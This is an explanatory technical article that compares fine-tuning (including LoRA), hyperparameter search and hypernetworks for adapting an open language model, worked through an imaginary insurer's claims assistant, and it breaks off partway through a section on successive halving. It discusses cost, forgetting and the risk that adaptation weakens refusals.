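# Fine-tuning, hyperparameter optimisation and hypernetworks: the cost, control and risk of three ways to adapt a pre-trained model

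## What it means to adapt a pre-trained model

A pre-trained model is a neural network that has already learned general abilities, such as writing fluent text or answering questions, from a large body of data. Adapting it means changing how it behaves on a particular task while keeping most of what it has learned. Developers can train the network further (fine-tuning), search for the settings that make this training work best (hyperparameter optimisation), or have a second network (a hypernetwork) produce the change directly. All three affect the numbers inside the network, which are also what training changes.

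### Weights, loss and the gradient step

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. A modern language model has billions of them, mostly in large matrices spread over many layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers x by a matrix W, applies some simpler operations and passes the result to the next layer. A forward pass is one run of the whole calculation from input to output, and it doesn't change the weights. For a language model, the input is text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output is a probability for every token that could come next. To write an answer, the software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs another forward pass.

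Training changes a model's weights, and it requires a loss, which is a number that measures how far the output is from the desired output. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual objective for language models as maximising the log-probability of each correct token, given the input and the tokens before it. Reversing the sign turns this into a loss to minimise. The loss on a token is about 0.7 when the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, and about 3.0 when that probability is 0.05.

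The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. A gradient step moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ is all the weights, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient and η is the step size, or learning rate.

A network with a single weight illustrates this. Its output is w times the input, the input is 2 and the desired output is 6. With w = 2, the output is 4, the squared error is 4 and the gradient is −8. A learning rate of 0.05 moves w to 2.4, and the error falls to 1.44. A learning rate of 0.3 overshoots, moving w to 4.4, and the error rises to 7.84. Only the learning rate differs between the two cases, so it determines whether the error falls or rises. The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that someone chooses outside the training run.

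### How the starting model comes about

Pre-training starts with random weights and takes a very large number of gradient steps to train a network to predict the next token in general text. The resulting network continues text well but is a poor assistant, because it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further on instructions paired with good responses, a stage called instruction tuning. *SHINE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats these two stages as the standard life cycle of a language model and follows the same sequence to train a hypernetwork.

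Safety training usually follows instruction tuning or overlaps with it. Developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or they reward safe answers over unsafe ones. The model that exists after all this training is the starting model, and its refusals and other safe conduct are its inherited safety behaviour. Safety training takes gradient steps on the same weights as the earlier training, and developers do not ordinarily isolate the refusals from later training, so a method that changes the weights can also change the refusals.

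### An insurer's claims assistant

An imaginary insurer has downloaded an open model with 8 billion weights, such as Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The developer has already instruction-tuned the model and trained it to refuse harmful requests. The insurer wants it to answer customers' questions about claims, such as whether a policy covers a burst pipe, how soon a customer must report a theft, and which receipts to send. The insurer has its policy documents, several thousand past questions with answers that claims staff approved, and a paragraph describing the job.

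It also wants the model to keep refusing harmful requests. These include requests unrelated to insurance, such as for instructions to build a weapon, and requests related to insurance, such as for a convincing fake repair invoice.

Most of the published evidence on the three methods comes from open models with 1 to 8 billion weights. The insurer's model is at the top of that range, so the experiments apply to it fairly directly. A company adapting a much larger model would have less relevant evidence.

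### The three methods in one notation

Write θ₀ for the weights of the starting model.

Fine-tuning searches for new weights. The insurer computes a training loss L_train on its past questions and approved answers, begins at θ₀ and takes gradient steps:

find θ, starting from θ₀, such that L_train(θ) is low

The result is θ₀ + Δθ, where Δθ is the accumulated change. Hu and colleagues point out that when every weight can change, Δθ contains as many numbers as θ₀, which for the insurer means 8 billion numbers for each task. Their method, LoRA, represents the change with far fewer numbers.

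Hyperparameter optimisation searches for settings, which the letter λ collects: the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and so on. Each λ leads training to its own end point θ*(λ), and the search compares those end points on validation data, which training did not use:

find λ such that L_val(θ*(λ)) is low

Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the problem in this form and explains that the second dataset is needed because a search that scored settings on the training data would favour those that overfitted it most. Strictly, θ*(λ) should be the best possible weights under λ, but Dong notes that training rarely reaches them. In practice, θ*(λ) means the weights that training did reach.

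Two sets of weights can have equally low training loss and still perform differently on new data. *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning* (Franceschi, Frasconi and colleagues, 2018) shows that training may then settle on the worse of the two, however long it runs. For the insurer, a low training loss is therefore weak evidence of a good claims assistant. Settings can affect which weights training settles on as well as how quickly it reaches them.

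A hypernetwork computes the change:

Δθ = H(c)

The conditioning input c might be the insurer's paragraph about the job or one of its policy documents. The hypernetwork H maps c to a weight change in a single forward pass, and the insurer adds this change to θ₀ without running any training of its own.

The name "hypernetwork" comes from *HyperNetworks* (2016), in which Ha, Dai and Le used a small network to generate the weights of a larger one. *A Brief Review of Hypernetworks in Deep Learning* (2023) distinguishes hypernetworks by whether their input is information about a task, the data itself or random noise. For language models, the usual input is now text. *Text-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) generates weight changes from a description of a task, and *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) generates them from documents. According to *vSFT* (2026), follow-up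 work has extended the idea to code repositories and to skills for AI agents. The *vSFT* method uses a hypernetwork to update an agent's weights repeatedly in response to a supervisor's spoken or written feedback.

### Why the three are not rivals on one level

Hyperparameter optimisation depends on fine-tuning, so the two are not alternatives. The quantity L_val(θ*(λ)) has no value until a training run has produced θ*(λ). Franceschi and colleagues describe this as "nesting two search problems", with an inner search for weights and an outer search for the configuration in which the inner one takes place. An insurer that fine-tunes has already chosen a λ, even if it did so by copying the defaults from a tutorial. Its remaining decision is how much effort to put into choosing a better one.

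Whether a number is a weight or a hyperparameter depends on whether the inner or outer search sets it. Franceschi and colleagues report that older search methods could handle from a few dozen to a few hundred hyperparameters, while methods that compute a gradient for the outer search can treat all the weights of a network layer as hyperparameters.

Hypernetworks complicate the picture, because H is a neural network with weights of its own (call them φ), and somebody has to train it. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, describe the usual procedure:

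1. The hypernetwork generates weights for the main model.
2. The main model, using those weights, attempts a task, and the software computes the loss.
3. The gradient of that loss passes back through the main model into the hypernetwork.
4. A gradient step changes φ and leaves the main model's own weights as they were.

Han and colleagues call this a bi-level problem too. They are partly right, because φ, like λ, sits at the outer level, and a single φ serves many tasks. But there is no inner search, because the hypernetwork makes one forward pass where fine-tuning would take thousands of gradient steps towards a θ for the insurer's task. After an ordinary search, the insurer keeps the weights and no longer needs the settings, whereas the builders of a hypernetwork keep φ and treat the weights it generates along the way as a means of finding φ.

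A hypernetwork's training took place earlier, on other tasks, and probably in another organisation. In *Text-to-LoRA*, Charakorn and colleagues trained their main hypernetworks on 479 tasks with 128 written descriptions each. They still had to choose settings such as the maximum learning rate, which was 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ when the hypernetwork learned directly from task data and 10⁻³ when it learned to reproduce existing weight changes. Training was unstable and often failed unless they chose the hypernetwork's initial weights carefully. The existing weight changes came from fine-tuning, so the second scheme depended on fine-tuning for its training data.

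A common argument for hypernetworks is that they avoid fine-tuning's sensitivity to hyperparameters. Both Charakorn and colleagues and Liu and colleagues list this sensitivity among the drawbacks their systems are meant to overcome. A hypernetwork does save the insurer the work of picking a learning rate. But its builders have already picked the learning rate, the training tasks and the form of the weight change, and the insurer inherits those choices whether or not they suit claims questions.

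The methods can also be combined in the other direction. Han and colleagues cite HyperDreamBooth, a system for personalising image generators, in which a hypernetwork supplies the initial values of a small set of added weights. The insurer could likewise start fine-tuning from a change generated by a hypernetwork, and use a search to choose the fine-tuning settings.

### Prompting and retrieval leave the weights alone

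The insurer could also change the model's answers without changing θ₀. Prompting means putting instructions, worked examples or the policy text into the input, ahead of the customer's question. Retrieval automates part of this by searching the insurer's documents for passages relevant to each question and adding them to the prompt. Dong treats the choice of passages as an optimisation problem, with a yes-or-no decision for each passage and a limit on the total number of tokens. Both methods change only the input, so removing the added text restores the model's original behaviour.

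Text added to the prompt has to be included with every question. It slows the answers down and uses up the context window, the limited span of text that the model can take in at once. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn et al.) adds that the quality of answers typically falls as the context grows. Charakorn and colleagues use context distillation to train their hypernetwork to make the model answer without a text roughly as it would with the text in the prompt. In effect, their system moves material out of the prompt and into the weights.

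Still, prompting is a stronger alternative than its simplicity suggests. In *Text-to-LoRA*, Charakorn and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same kind of model as the insurer's, on ten benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The model alone averaged 73.2. It averaged 75.9 when a description of the task was placed before each question, and 76.9 when its weights were changed using an update generated from such a description. The prompt alone therefore raised the average by 2.7 points, compared with 3.7 for the weight change.

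On Mistral-7B-Instruct, an older open model of similar size, the corresponding averages were 55.8, 60.6 and 67.7, so the prompt accounted for about 40% of the gain. A stronger starting model may leave less for weight changes to add on familiar kinds of question, but two models are limited evidence, and none of the benchmarks resembles the work of a claims desk. The insurer should compare any adapted model with the starting model plus a well-written prompt, because a comparison with the starting model alone will overstate the benefit of adaptation.

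### Cost, control and risk

Cost is the computing time, memory, data and staff work that a method needs, counted before first use, for each new task and for each answer. Control is how far the user can decide in advance what the adapted model will do, check that it does so and undo the change if it does not. Risk is the chance that adaptation weakens the model's inherited safety behaviour. Researchers usually measure this by the harmful-response rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully, as scored by a specified judge.

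Risk is the easiest of these for the insurer to overlook. The insurer's L_train and L_val both measure how well the model answers claims questions, and the hypernetwork's builder chose a loss for their own purposes. Unless someone adds harmful requests to the training data or the tests, a model that has stopped refusing the request for a fake invoice can score as well as one that still refuses it.

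## Fine-tuning: changing the weights by further training

Fine-tuning continues training the starting model on new data, usually far less than was used to produce it. The insurer can supply approved answers, comparisons between answers, or scores for answers the model has written. It can train all 8 billion weights or only a small addition to them.

### One step of supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning uses questions paired with good answers. Suppose that one of the insurer's pairs asks how soon a customer must report a theft, and that the approved answer begins "Within 14 days". The software runs a forward pass on the question and answer together and reads off the probability of each token in the approved answer. The loss adds up the negative log-probabilities of those tokens:

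L = −Σ log π(y*_t | x, y*_<t)

where π is the model's probability, x is the question, y*_t is token number t of the approved answer and y*_<t is all the approved tokens before it. Say the model gives "Within" a probability of 0.9, "14" a probability of 0.05 and "days" a probability of 0.8. The three losses are about 0.1, 3.0 and 0.2, so nearly all of the total comes from the number that the model had wrong.

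A backward pass then computes the gradient of the loss, working back through the layers, and the software normally averages it over a batch of examples. An optimiser, usually Adam, turns the gradient into a step. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient squared, and uses them to scale that weight's step. After the step, "14" is a little more probable in this position, and the software moves on to the next batch.

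The earlier tokens all come from the approved answer, even where the model would have written something else. Researchers call a model that produces outputs a policy, and they call this training off-policy because the text comes from a source other than the model being trained.

### Preferences and rewards

Claims staff may find it easier to pick the better of two drafts than to write an ideal answer. Preference training learns from such choices. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, use a preference loss called SimPO, which in their version is

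L = −log σ(log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x) − 1)

Here y_w is the better answer, y_l is the worse one, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the model assigns the two answers equal probability, the loss is about 1.3. If it assigns the better one 20 times the probability of the worse one, the loss is about 0.13. The loss depends only on the gap between the answers, so training can lower it by making the worse answer less likely as well as by making the better one more likely. The supervised loss includes no bad answers for training to make less likely.

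Reinforcement learning needs no approved answers. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program or a judge gives each one a reward. Subtracting the group's average reward from an answer's reward gives its advantage A, and the loss for an answer y to a question x is −A log π(y | x). If one answer out of four states the right deadline and earns 1 while the others earn 0, its advantage is 0.75 and each of the others has −0.25. The training step then makes the correct answer more likely and the others less likely. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This is called on-policy training because the model learns from its own current output. Most of the experiments below use an on-policy method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation).

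The insurer would find it hard to automate the reward, because a program can check a deadline but can't easily check whether a reply to someone whose house has flooded is tactful.

The signals also differ greatly in how much information they carry. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by John Schulman and others at the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that supervised data provides roughly one bit per token, while this kind of reinforcement learning provides roughly one bit per answer, because each answer receives a single reward. With answers a thousand tokens long, reinforcement learning provides about a thousandth as much information per token.

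### LoRA and its arithmetic

Any of these losses can train every weight in the model or only an adapter. LoRA, the most common adapter, replaces each weight matrix W that it adapts with

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

W stays frozen, and training changes only B and A. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank r is 16, A is 16 by 4,096 and B is 4,096 by 16. Each has 65,536 entries, so LoRA trains 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% as many as the 16,777,216 in W.

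An input to this layer is a list of 4,096 numbers. A reduces the list to 16, and B expands those into a correction to all 4,096 outputs of W. The correction can vary in only 16 independent directions, however long training runs. Hu and colleagues proposed LoRA on the hypothesis that adaptation needs few such directions, and they found that one or two were enough in some tests on GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights.

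Training begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the product BA is zero and the adapted model is at first identical to the starting model. The constant α sets the strength of the correction, and dividing by r keeps the early updates about the same size at any rank. Thinking Machines found that the early learning curves at different ranks were nearly identical.

After training, the insurer can compute W′ and store it in place of W. The adapted model then runs exactly as fast as the original. Subtracting the same product from W′ recovers W.

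### Memory for an 8-billion-weight model

Full fine-tuning needs memory for the model's weights and, for each trained weight, a gradient and Adam's two averages. Thinking Machines note that developers often store these extra numbers at higher precision than the weights. The estimate below assumes 2 bytes for each weight of the starting model, 4 bytes for every other number, and an adapter that covers all the large matrices. Thinking Machines count 0.70 billion adapter weights for Llama-3.1-8B at rank 256. The count is proportional to rank, so a rank-16 adapter has about 44 million.

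| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 16 | LoRA, rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers trained | 8 billion | 44 million | 700 million |
| Starting model's weights | 16 GB | 16 GB | 16 GB |
| Adapter weights | none | 0.2 GB | 2.8 GB |
| Gradients | 32 GB | 0.2 GB | 2.8 GB |
| Adam's averages | 64 GB | 0.4 GB | 5.6 GB |
| Total | 112 GB | about 17 GB | about 27 GB |

These totals leave out activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. Activations grow with the batch size and the length of the text, and can add many gigabytes under either method. Full fine-tuning needs another 32 GB if the developer also keeps a master copy of the weights at 4 bytes each, but only 64 GB in total if every value is stored in 2 bytes. Hu and colleagues report that LoRA reduced the memory needed to train GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Their figure for full fine-tuning is about 7 bytes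 per weight, half of the 14 assumed here, so the estimate for full fine-tuning is rough. The LoRA estimate is more reliable because most of it is memory for the frozen model.

LoRA saves less computation than memory. Full fine-tuning does three calculations of equal size for each matrix: the forward pass, the gradient passed back to earlier layers, and the gradient of the matrix itself. LoRA skips the last of these and adds a small amount of work for A and B. For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16, LoRA needs 67.4% of the computation that full fine-tuning does.

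### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Training only 0.5% of the parameters might reduce quality. To find out when it does, Thinking Machines compared LoRA, at ranks from 1 to 512, with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. They searched for the best learning rate separately in each condition, because LoRA's is about ten times higher than full fine-tuning's.

On supervised data, high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning followed nearly the same learning curve. Lower ranks kept up at first but then fell behind, and the lowest did so soonest. Thinking Machines attribute this to the adapter running out of capacity. Earlier research suggests that a network can store about 2 bits per weight, which would give the insurer's rank-16 adapter room for about 88 million bits. Memorising 5,000 approved answers of 200 tokens each would take about one million. The 2-bit figure comes from artificial datasets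 and very long training, so it isn't a precise limit, but the insurer has a wide margin.

The choice of layers to adapt matters more than the number of weights trained. A transformer, the design behind current language models, alternates attention layers with MLP layers. Attention layers let each token use information from the others, while MLP layers process each token separately and hold most of the weights. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, and many developers did the same. In the Thinking Machines experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, an attention-only adapter with 0.25 billion weights did clearly worse than an MLP-only adapter with 0.24 billion. Adding attention to the MLP adapter didn't improve results.

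In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning. This is less surprising given how little information the training supplies. About 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provide at most 320,000 bits, at one bit per attempt, while a rank-1 adapter for this model has 3 million weights.

Large batches were the exception. On a set of 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA's performance fell more than full fine-tuning's as the batch size grew, and raising the rank didn't help. Both methods did best with small batches anyway, so a developer can usually avoid the problem.

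Other comparisons have been less favourable to LoRA. On Llama-2-7B, Biderman and colleagues found in 2024 that ranks 16 and 64 trailed full fine-tuning on code and mathematics. Rank 256 closed the gap for instruction tuning but not for continued pre-training, which fits the capacity explanation because continued pre-training uses much more text. Some other gaps may come from unequal tuning. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained two 400-million-weight models to label prompts as safe or unsafe, and full fine-tuning led LoRA by 2 to 3 percentage points at conventional learning rates. The lead disappeared when they chose the learning rates for both methods by the same search. They ran that search only on their encoder, a type of model that reads text without generating it, so the result is only suggestive for a claims assistant.

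### Equal scores, different weights

A match on the new task leaves open what happened to everything else the model could do. Forgetting is the loss of abilities that the starting model had before fine-tuning. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, measure it as the average fall in accuracy over M tasks that were not the target of training:

forgetting = (1/M) Σ [accuracy before on task j − accuracy after on task j]

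Average forgetting can hide a large loss on a single task. If a model loses 30 points in coding and nothing on five other tasks, its average forgetting is only 5 points.

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) searched the weight matrices for the source of forgetting. They studied LLaMA2-7B after training on code or mathematics, and RoBERTa-base, a much smaller model, on six classification tasks where LoRA and full fine-tuning reached equal accuracy. They used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into directions (singular vectors) and ranks them by strength (singular values). The strongest directions affect the layer's output most.

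For each of the ten strongest directions in a fine-tuned matrix, the researchers computed its cosine similarity with every direction in the original matrix. A similarity of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A fine-tuned direction y_j is an intruder dimension if even its closest match among the original directions x_i falls below a threshold ε:

max_i cos(y_j, x_i) < ε

Full fine-tuning made small adjustments to directions already in the weights and added almost no strong new ones. LoRA did add strong new directions, at ranks up to 256 on LLaMA2-7B. On mathematics, they disappeared only at rank 2,048, where the update is no longer very low-rank.

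To test whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting or merely accompany it, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank the strongest one in each matrix and retested the model. In a LLaMA2-7B model that LoRA had adapted to mathematics, reducing these directions to 30% of their strength lowered test accuracy by 0.1% and removed a third of the forgetting, measured here as the rise in loss on pre-training text. Shrinking original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse. These results are good evidence that intruder dimensions contribute to forgetting, and they also mean that much of what LoRA had changed was unnecessary for the task.

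After training on a single task, LoRA models usually forgot less than fully fine-tuned ones, but they forgot more at high learning rates. They also forgot more when the researchers trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence and merged each adapter into the weights before starting the next, because each task added new intruder dimensions. An insurer that updates its assistant whenever its policies change would do better to train each new adapter from the starting model than from one with earlier adapters merged in, although the evidence for this comes from a model with only 125 million weights.

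Models trained with α fixed at 8 matched the task scores of those trained with α = 2r, but they had more intruder dimensions and forgot more. Thinking Machines fixed α at 32, which equals 2r only at rank 16. They measured loss and reward on the tasks they trained models on, so their finding that LoRA matches full fine-tuning applies to how well models learn those tasks and provides little evidence about how much they forget.

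### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

The training signal also affects forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, using either supervised examples or GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. They trained dozens of models under different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached. As the new skill improved, scores on older abilities barely moved with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised training, most steeply in mathematics.

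The researchers then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. The best they found was drift, the average divergence between the starting model π₀ and the fine-tuned model π on questions x from the new task τ:

drift = E_{x∼τ} [KL(π₀ ‖ π)], where KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ_y π₀(y | x) log [π₀(y | x) / π(y | x)]

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Suppose the starting model splits its probability evenly between two answers. If fine-tuning shifts the split to 60/40, the divergence is 0.02. If the split becomes 90/10, the divergence is 0.51. Computing drift requires only questions from the new task, which is useful because nobody can list every ability a model might lose.

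Drift accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96) in a toy experiment with a small image classifier, but R² was 0.71 in the language models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) quotes 0.96 without mentioning that it comes from the toy experiment, which makes the relationship sound stronger than it is for a model like the insurer's. Measures of how far the weights had moved predicted forgetting much less well even in the toy experiment, with R² between 0.34 and 0.58.

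The toy experiment also shows why reinforcement learning might drift less from the original model. The classifier had to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. The supervised labels were one arbitrary choice among many correct ones, and training pulled the model towards that choice. Reinforcement learning rewarded any correct label, so the model could keep whichever one it already favoured. When the researchers computed the correct labelling closest to the original model's predictions and used it for supervised training, the model forgot less than under reinforcement learning. Supervised training can therefore preserve old abilities well when its labels closely match the original model's predictions.

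Unlike supervised training, reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers and pushes the model away from wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these two differences separately on the science task. Reinforcement learning using only the model's correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO. SimPO, which pushes the model away from wrong answers but took all its answers from outside, caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. This suggests that old abilities are preserved by training on the model's own answers. It also suggests that preference training on ready-made pairs does not especially protect against forgetting, although the evidence for this comes from one loss and one task.

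Chen and colleagues reached the same view independently, using Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion weights. Some versions of reinforcement learning explicitly penalise drift, but removing the penalty made little difference in most of their tests. They also found a remedy that takes less compute. The model writes fresh answers at the start of each pass over the data, and the correct ones are used for supervised training. Training only on answers from the starting model was not enough.

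Two theoretical papers offer possible reasons why supervised training is prone to forgetting. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) represents a model as a mixture of an old skill and a new one, and shows that supervised training on new data alone drives the old skill's share to zero. Mixing old examples into the data restores that share to exactly the proportion of old examples in the data. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves for a simple classifier that even correct examples can cause forgetting, because training fits their style as well as their content. The insurer's approved answers, all in the same house style, would be an example. Both results come from models far simpler than a language model.

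### Two challenges from 2026

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, dispute that drift explains forgetting. They adapted Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to science questions and found that the model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its old abilities than the supervised one, even though it had diverged further from the starting model. They propose looking instead at circuits, the sets of internal components that carry out a task. The reinforcement-learning model kept about 68% of the attention heads (the separate units within attention layers) in the original circuit, compared with 52% for the supervised model.

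The findings of Rojas Nunez and colleagues conflict less with those of Shenfeld and colleagues than they appear to. Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured divergence on the old tasks, whereas the law proposed by Shenfeld and colleagues concerns divergence on the new one. They also started reinforcement learning from the model that had already been through supervised training, so the resulting model had more training and more opportunity to diverge. Their result does show that a model's reported drift depends on which questions are used to measure it.

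Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) raise a more serious challenge in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. They argue that the supervised baseline appeared to cause forgetting because researchers ran it with aggressive settings. When they compared two supervised runs of Qwen2.5-7B on a tool-use task, the run with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but kept 9.27 points more on older abilities. They also reran Chen and colleagues' worst case of supervised forgetting, which used Llama-3.1-8B, and found settings that matched GRPO's score on the new task with essentially no loss elsewhere.

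Chen and colleagues had considered and rejected this possibility. In their tests, a lower learning rate reduced forgetting but never matched the higher rate's score on the target task, even with more passes over the data. But they compared only two learning rates. Joshi and colleagues also varied the batch size, and smaller batches give the model more steps to learn the task at a low learning rate.

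They then compared supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation fine-tuning, an on-policy method. In self-distillation, the model writes an answer, and a copy of the model that has the approved answer in its prompt supplies the target probabilities. For each method, they chose the settings with the highest sum of the gain on the new task and the change in old abilities. On science questions, the supervised model gained 34.6 points on the new task and lost 1.4 on old abilities, while the self-distilled model gained 37.0 and lost 3.2. On tool use, both gained 28.5. On American bar-exam questions, self-distillation was clearly better: it gained 26.7 and lost 5.4, while supervised fine-tuning gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. Self-distillation also tolerated a wider range of learning rates before forgetting became severe.

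On balance, supervised fine-tuning doesn't have to cause severe forgetting, at least in models of this size. Training on the model's own answers still makes forgetting easier to avoid, and on some tasks it gives a better result even after careful tuning. Joshi and colleagues did not rerun the 3-billion-weight experiments in *RL's Razor*, where supervised training did worse even after dozens of runs with varied settings. They also left LoRA to future work, so the insurer can't assume that the same settings would limit forgetting with an adapter.

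Their results do give the insurer a reason to test for forgetting directly. Neither the training loss nor the distance the weights had moved showed which runs forgot badly, and multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable. Most of the damage appeared when the model had to write something, such as code, a worked solution, a reply that followed precise instructions or a response to a harmful request. Drift on the new task might have given a warning, but Joshi and colleagues did not track it. For now, the insurer needs to have each candidate model write answers to questions unrelated to claims, and compare them with the starting model's.

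## Hyperparameter optimisation: searching for the training settings

Joshi and colleagues greatly reduced forgetting in supervised fine-tuning by changing only the learning rate and the batch size. Such settings have to be chosen before a fine-tuning run begins. Hyperparameter optimisation chooses them by trying different combinations and keeping the one that scores best on the validation data.

### A search in two levels

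Written out in full, the search has an outer and an inner level:

outer: choose λ from Λ to minimise L_val(θ*(λ))

inner: θ*(λ) is the θ that minimises L_train(θ, λ)

Here Λ is the set of settings the search may try. Franceschi and colleagues illustrate the two levels with ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights to the training loss. For example, a model might have a single weight w, a training example whose answer is 3 and a validation example whose answer is 2, both with an input of 1. The inner level minimises (w − 3)² + λw², which gives w = 3/(1 + λ). With no penalty, w is 3 and the squared error on the validation example is 1. With λ = 0.5, w is 2 and the error is zero. With λ = 2, w is 1 and the error is 1 again. The outer level therefore selects λ = 0.5. If it scored the settings on the training example instead, it would select λ = 0, because any penalty moves w away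 from 3.

In this example each λ leads to exactly one w. Neural networks usually have many sets of weights that fit the training data equally well, and *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this makes the link between settings and weights ambiguous. *Far-HO* (2018), which describes a software package for two-level problems, resolves the ambiguity in theory by giving each λ the score of its best inner solution. The pessimistic convention uses the worst one, and Dong notes that the two conventions can give different answers.

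Real searches avoid the question by replacing the inner minimisation with a fixed number of training steps, an approach that *Learning Discrete Structures for Graph Neural Networks* (2019) calls standard:

θ_t = Φ(θ_{t−1}, λ) for t = 1, …, T

Φ is one training step, and the outer level scores θ_T, the weights after the last step. Using θ_T in place of the exact minimum changes which settings are useful. The learning rate does not affect where the minimum of a loss lies, so it would drop out of the ideal formula. But it does affect how far T steps get and in which direction, and in practice it is usually the most important setting.

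### What each setting does to the weight change

| Setting | Effect on the weight change |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | Sets the length of each step. Under Adam, every trained number moves by roughly the learning rate at each step. |
| Schedule | Usually raises the learning rate over the first few per cent of steps (warm-up), then lowers it towards the end. |
| Batch size | Sets how many examples share a step. Larger batches give steadier gradients but fewer steps. |
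| Passes over the data | Multiplies the number of steps, which leaves more room for both learning and memorising. |
| Rank | Limits the number of independent directions in which the change to each matrix can vary. |
| α | Scales the adapter's contribution to the layer's output. |
| Layers adapted | Determines which matrices change at all. |
| Weight decay | Pulls trained numbers towards zero. With LoRA this shrinks the change, but in full fine-tuning it shrinks the model's own weights. |
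| Dropout | Blanks random parts of the adapter's input during training, so that the change does not rely on a few of them. |

The settings interact. With 5,000 approved answers, a batch size of 16 gives the insurer about 313 steps per pass, and a batch size of 128 gives about 40. If the learning rate stays the same, the adapter's weights can change much less per pass with the larger batch, so a fair test of batch size has to vary the learning rate too.

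Some settings even duplicate one another. LoRA has four that control the size of its updates: α, separate learning rates for A and B, and the size of the random numbers that A starts with. Thinking Machines show that, under Adam, training depends on only two combinations of them:

α × init_A × LR_B and init_A / LR_A

The product sets how fast the model's output begins to change, and the ratio sets how many steps A takes to move far from its random start. For example, halving α while doubling B's learning rate leaves training unchanged. The insurer can therefore fix α and the initial size of A at their usual values and still get the same range of training behaviour by adjusting the two learning rates. Thinking Machines could not improve on the common defaults, which use the same learning rate for both matrices.

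### Grid, random and Bayesian search

*A Gradient-based Bilevel Optimization Approach for Tuning Hyperparameters in Machine Learning* (2020) names grid search and random search as the most widely used methods. For a grid search, the insurer lists a few values for each setting and trains a model for every combination. Three learning rates, three batch sizes and three ranks require 27 training runs.

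In a random search, the insurer gives each setting a range and draws every combination at random. Twenty-seven random runs test 27 different learning rates, whereas the grid tests three, nine times each. This wider coverage is a clear advantage when one setting matters much more than the others. The insurer should draw learning rates on a logarithmic scale, because a uniform draw between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³ would land above 10⁻⁴ about 90% of the time and hardly test the lower values.

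Neither method uses the results of earlier runs to choose later ones. Bayesian optimisation does:

1. Train and score a few combinations.
2. Fit a statistical model, often a Gaussian process, that predicts the validation loss of any untried combination and how uncertain that prediction is.
3. Pick the combination with the greatest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which it would beat the lowest loss so far, counting a failure to beat it as zero.
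4. Train and score that combination, add the result to the data and return to step 2.

Suppose the lowest loss so far is 1.00. The statistical model predicts a loss of 0.98 for one combination, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and 1.02 for another, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The expected improvements are about 0.020 and 0.031, so the method tries the second combination despite its higher predicted loss, because the actual loss might turn out to be far lower. All 27 runs of a grid can take place at once, but basic Bayesian optimisation does its runs one after another because it needs each score to choose the next combination.

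All these methods treat training as a black box that takes settings and returns a score. When a setting is continuous, a search can instead compute the gradient of the validation loss with respect to it, for example by backpropagating through the training steps. Dong notes that black-box search suits discrete settings, such as the rank and the choice of layers. A hypernetwork can also learn to predict the trained weights from the settings, as the next section explains.

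### Successive halving

Most poor settings show poor results early in training, so successive halving saves computation by stopping them then. Karnin and colleagues proposed the algorithm in 2013 for a related problem, and *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) applied it to hyperparameters. That version trains every configuration (a combination of settings) briefly, discards the worse half, and trains the rest further, repeating until one remains. By default, *Hyperband* (2016) keeps a third of the configurations each round and trains them for three times as long.

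With 27 configurations, a factor of 3 and a full run of 27 units of training, the rounds are as follows:

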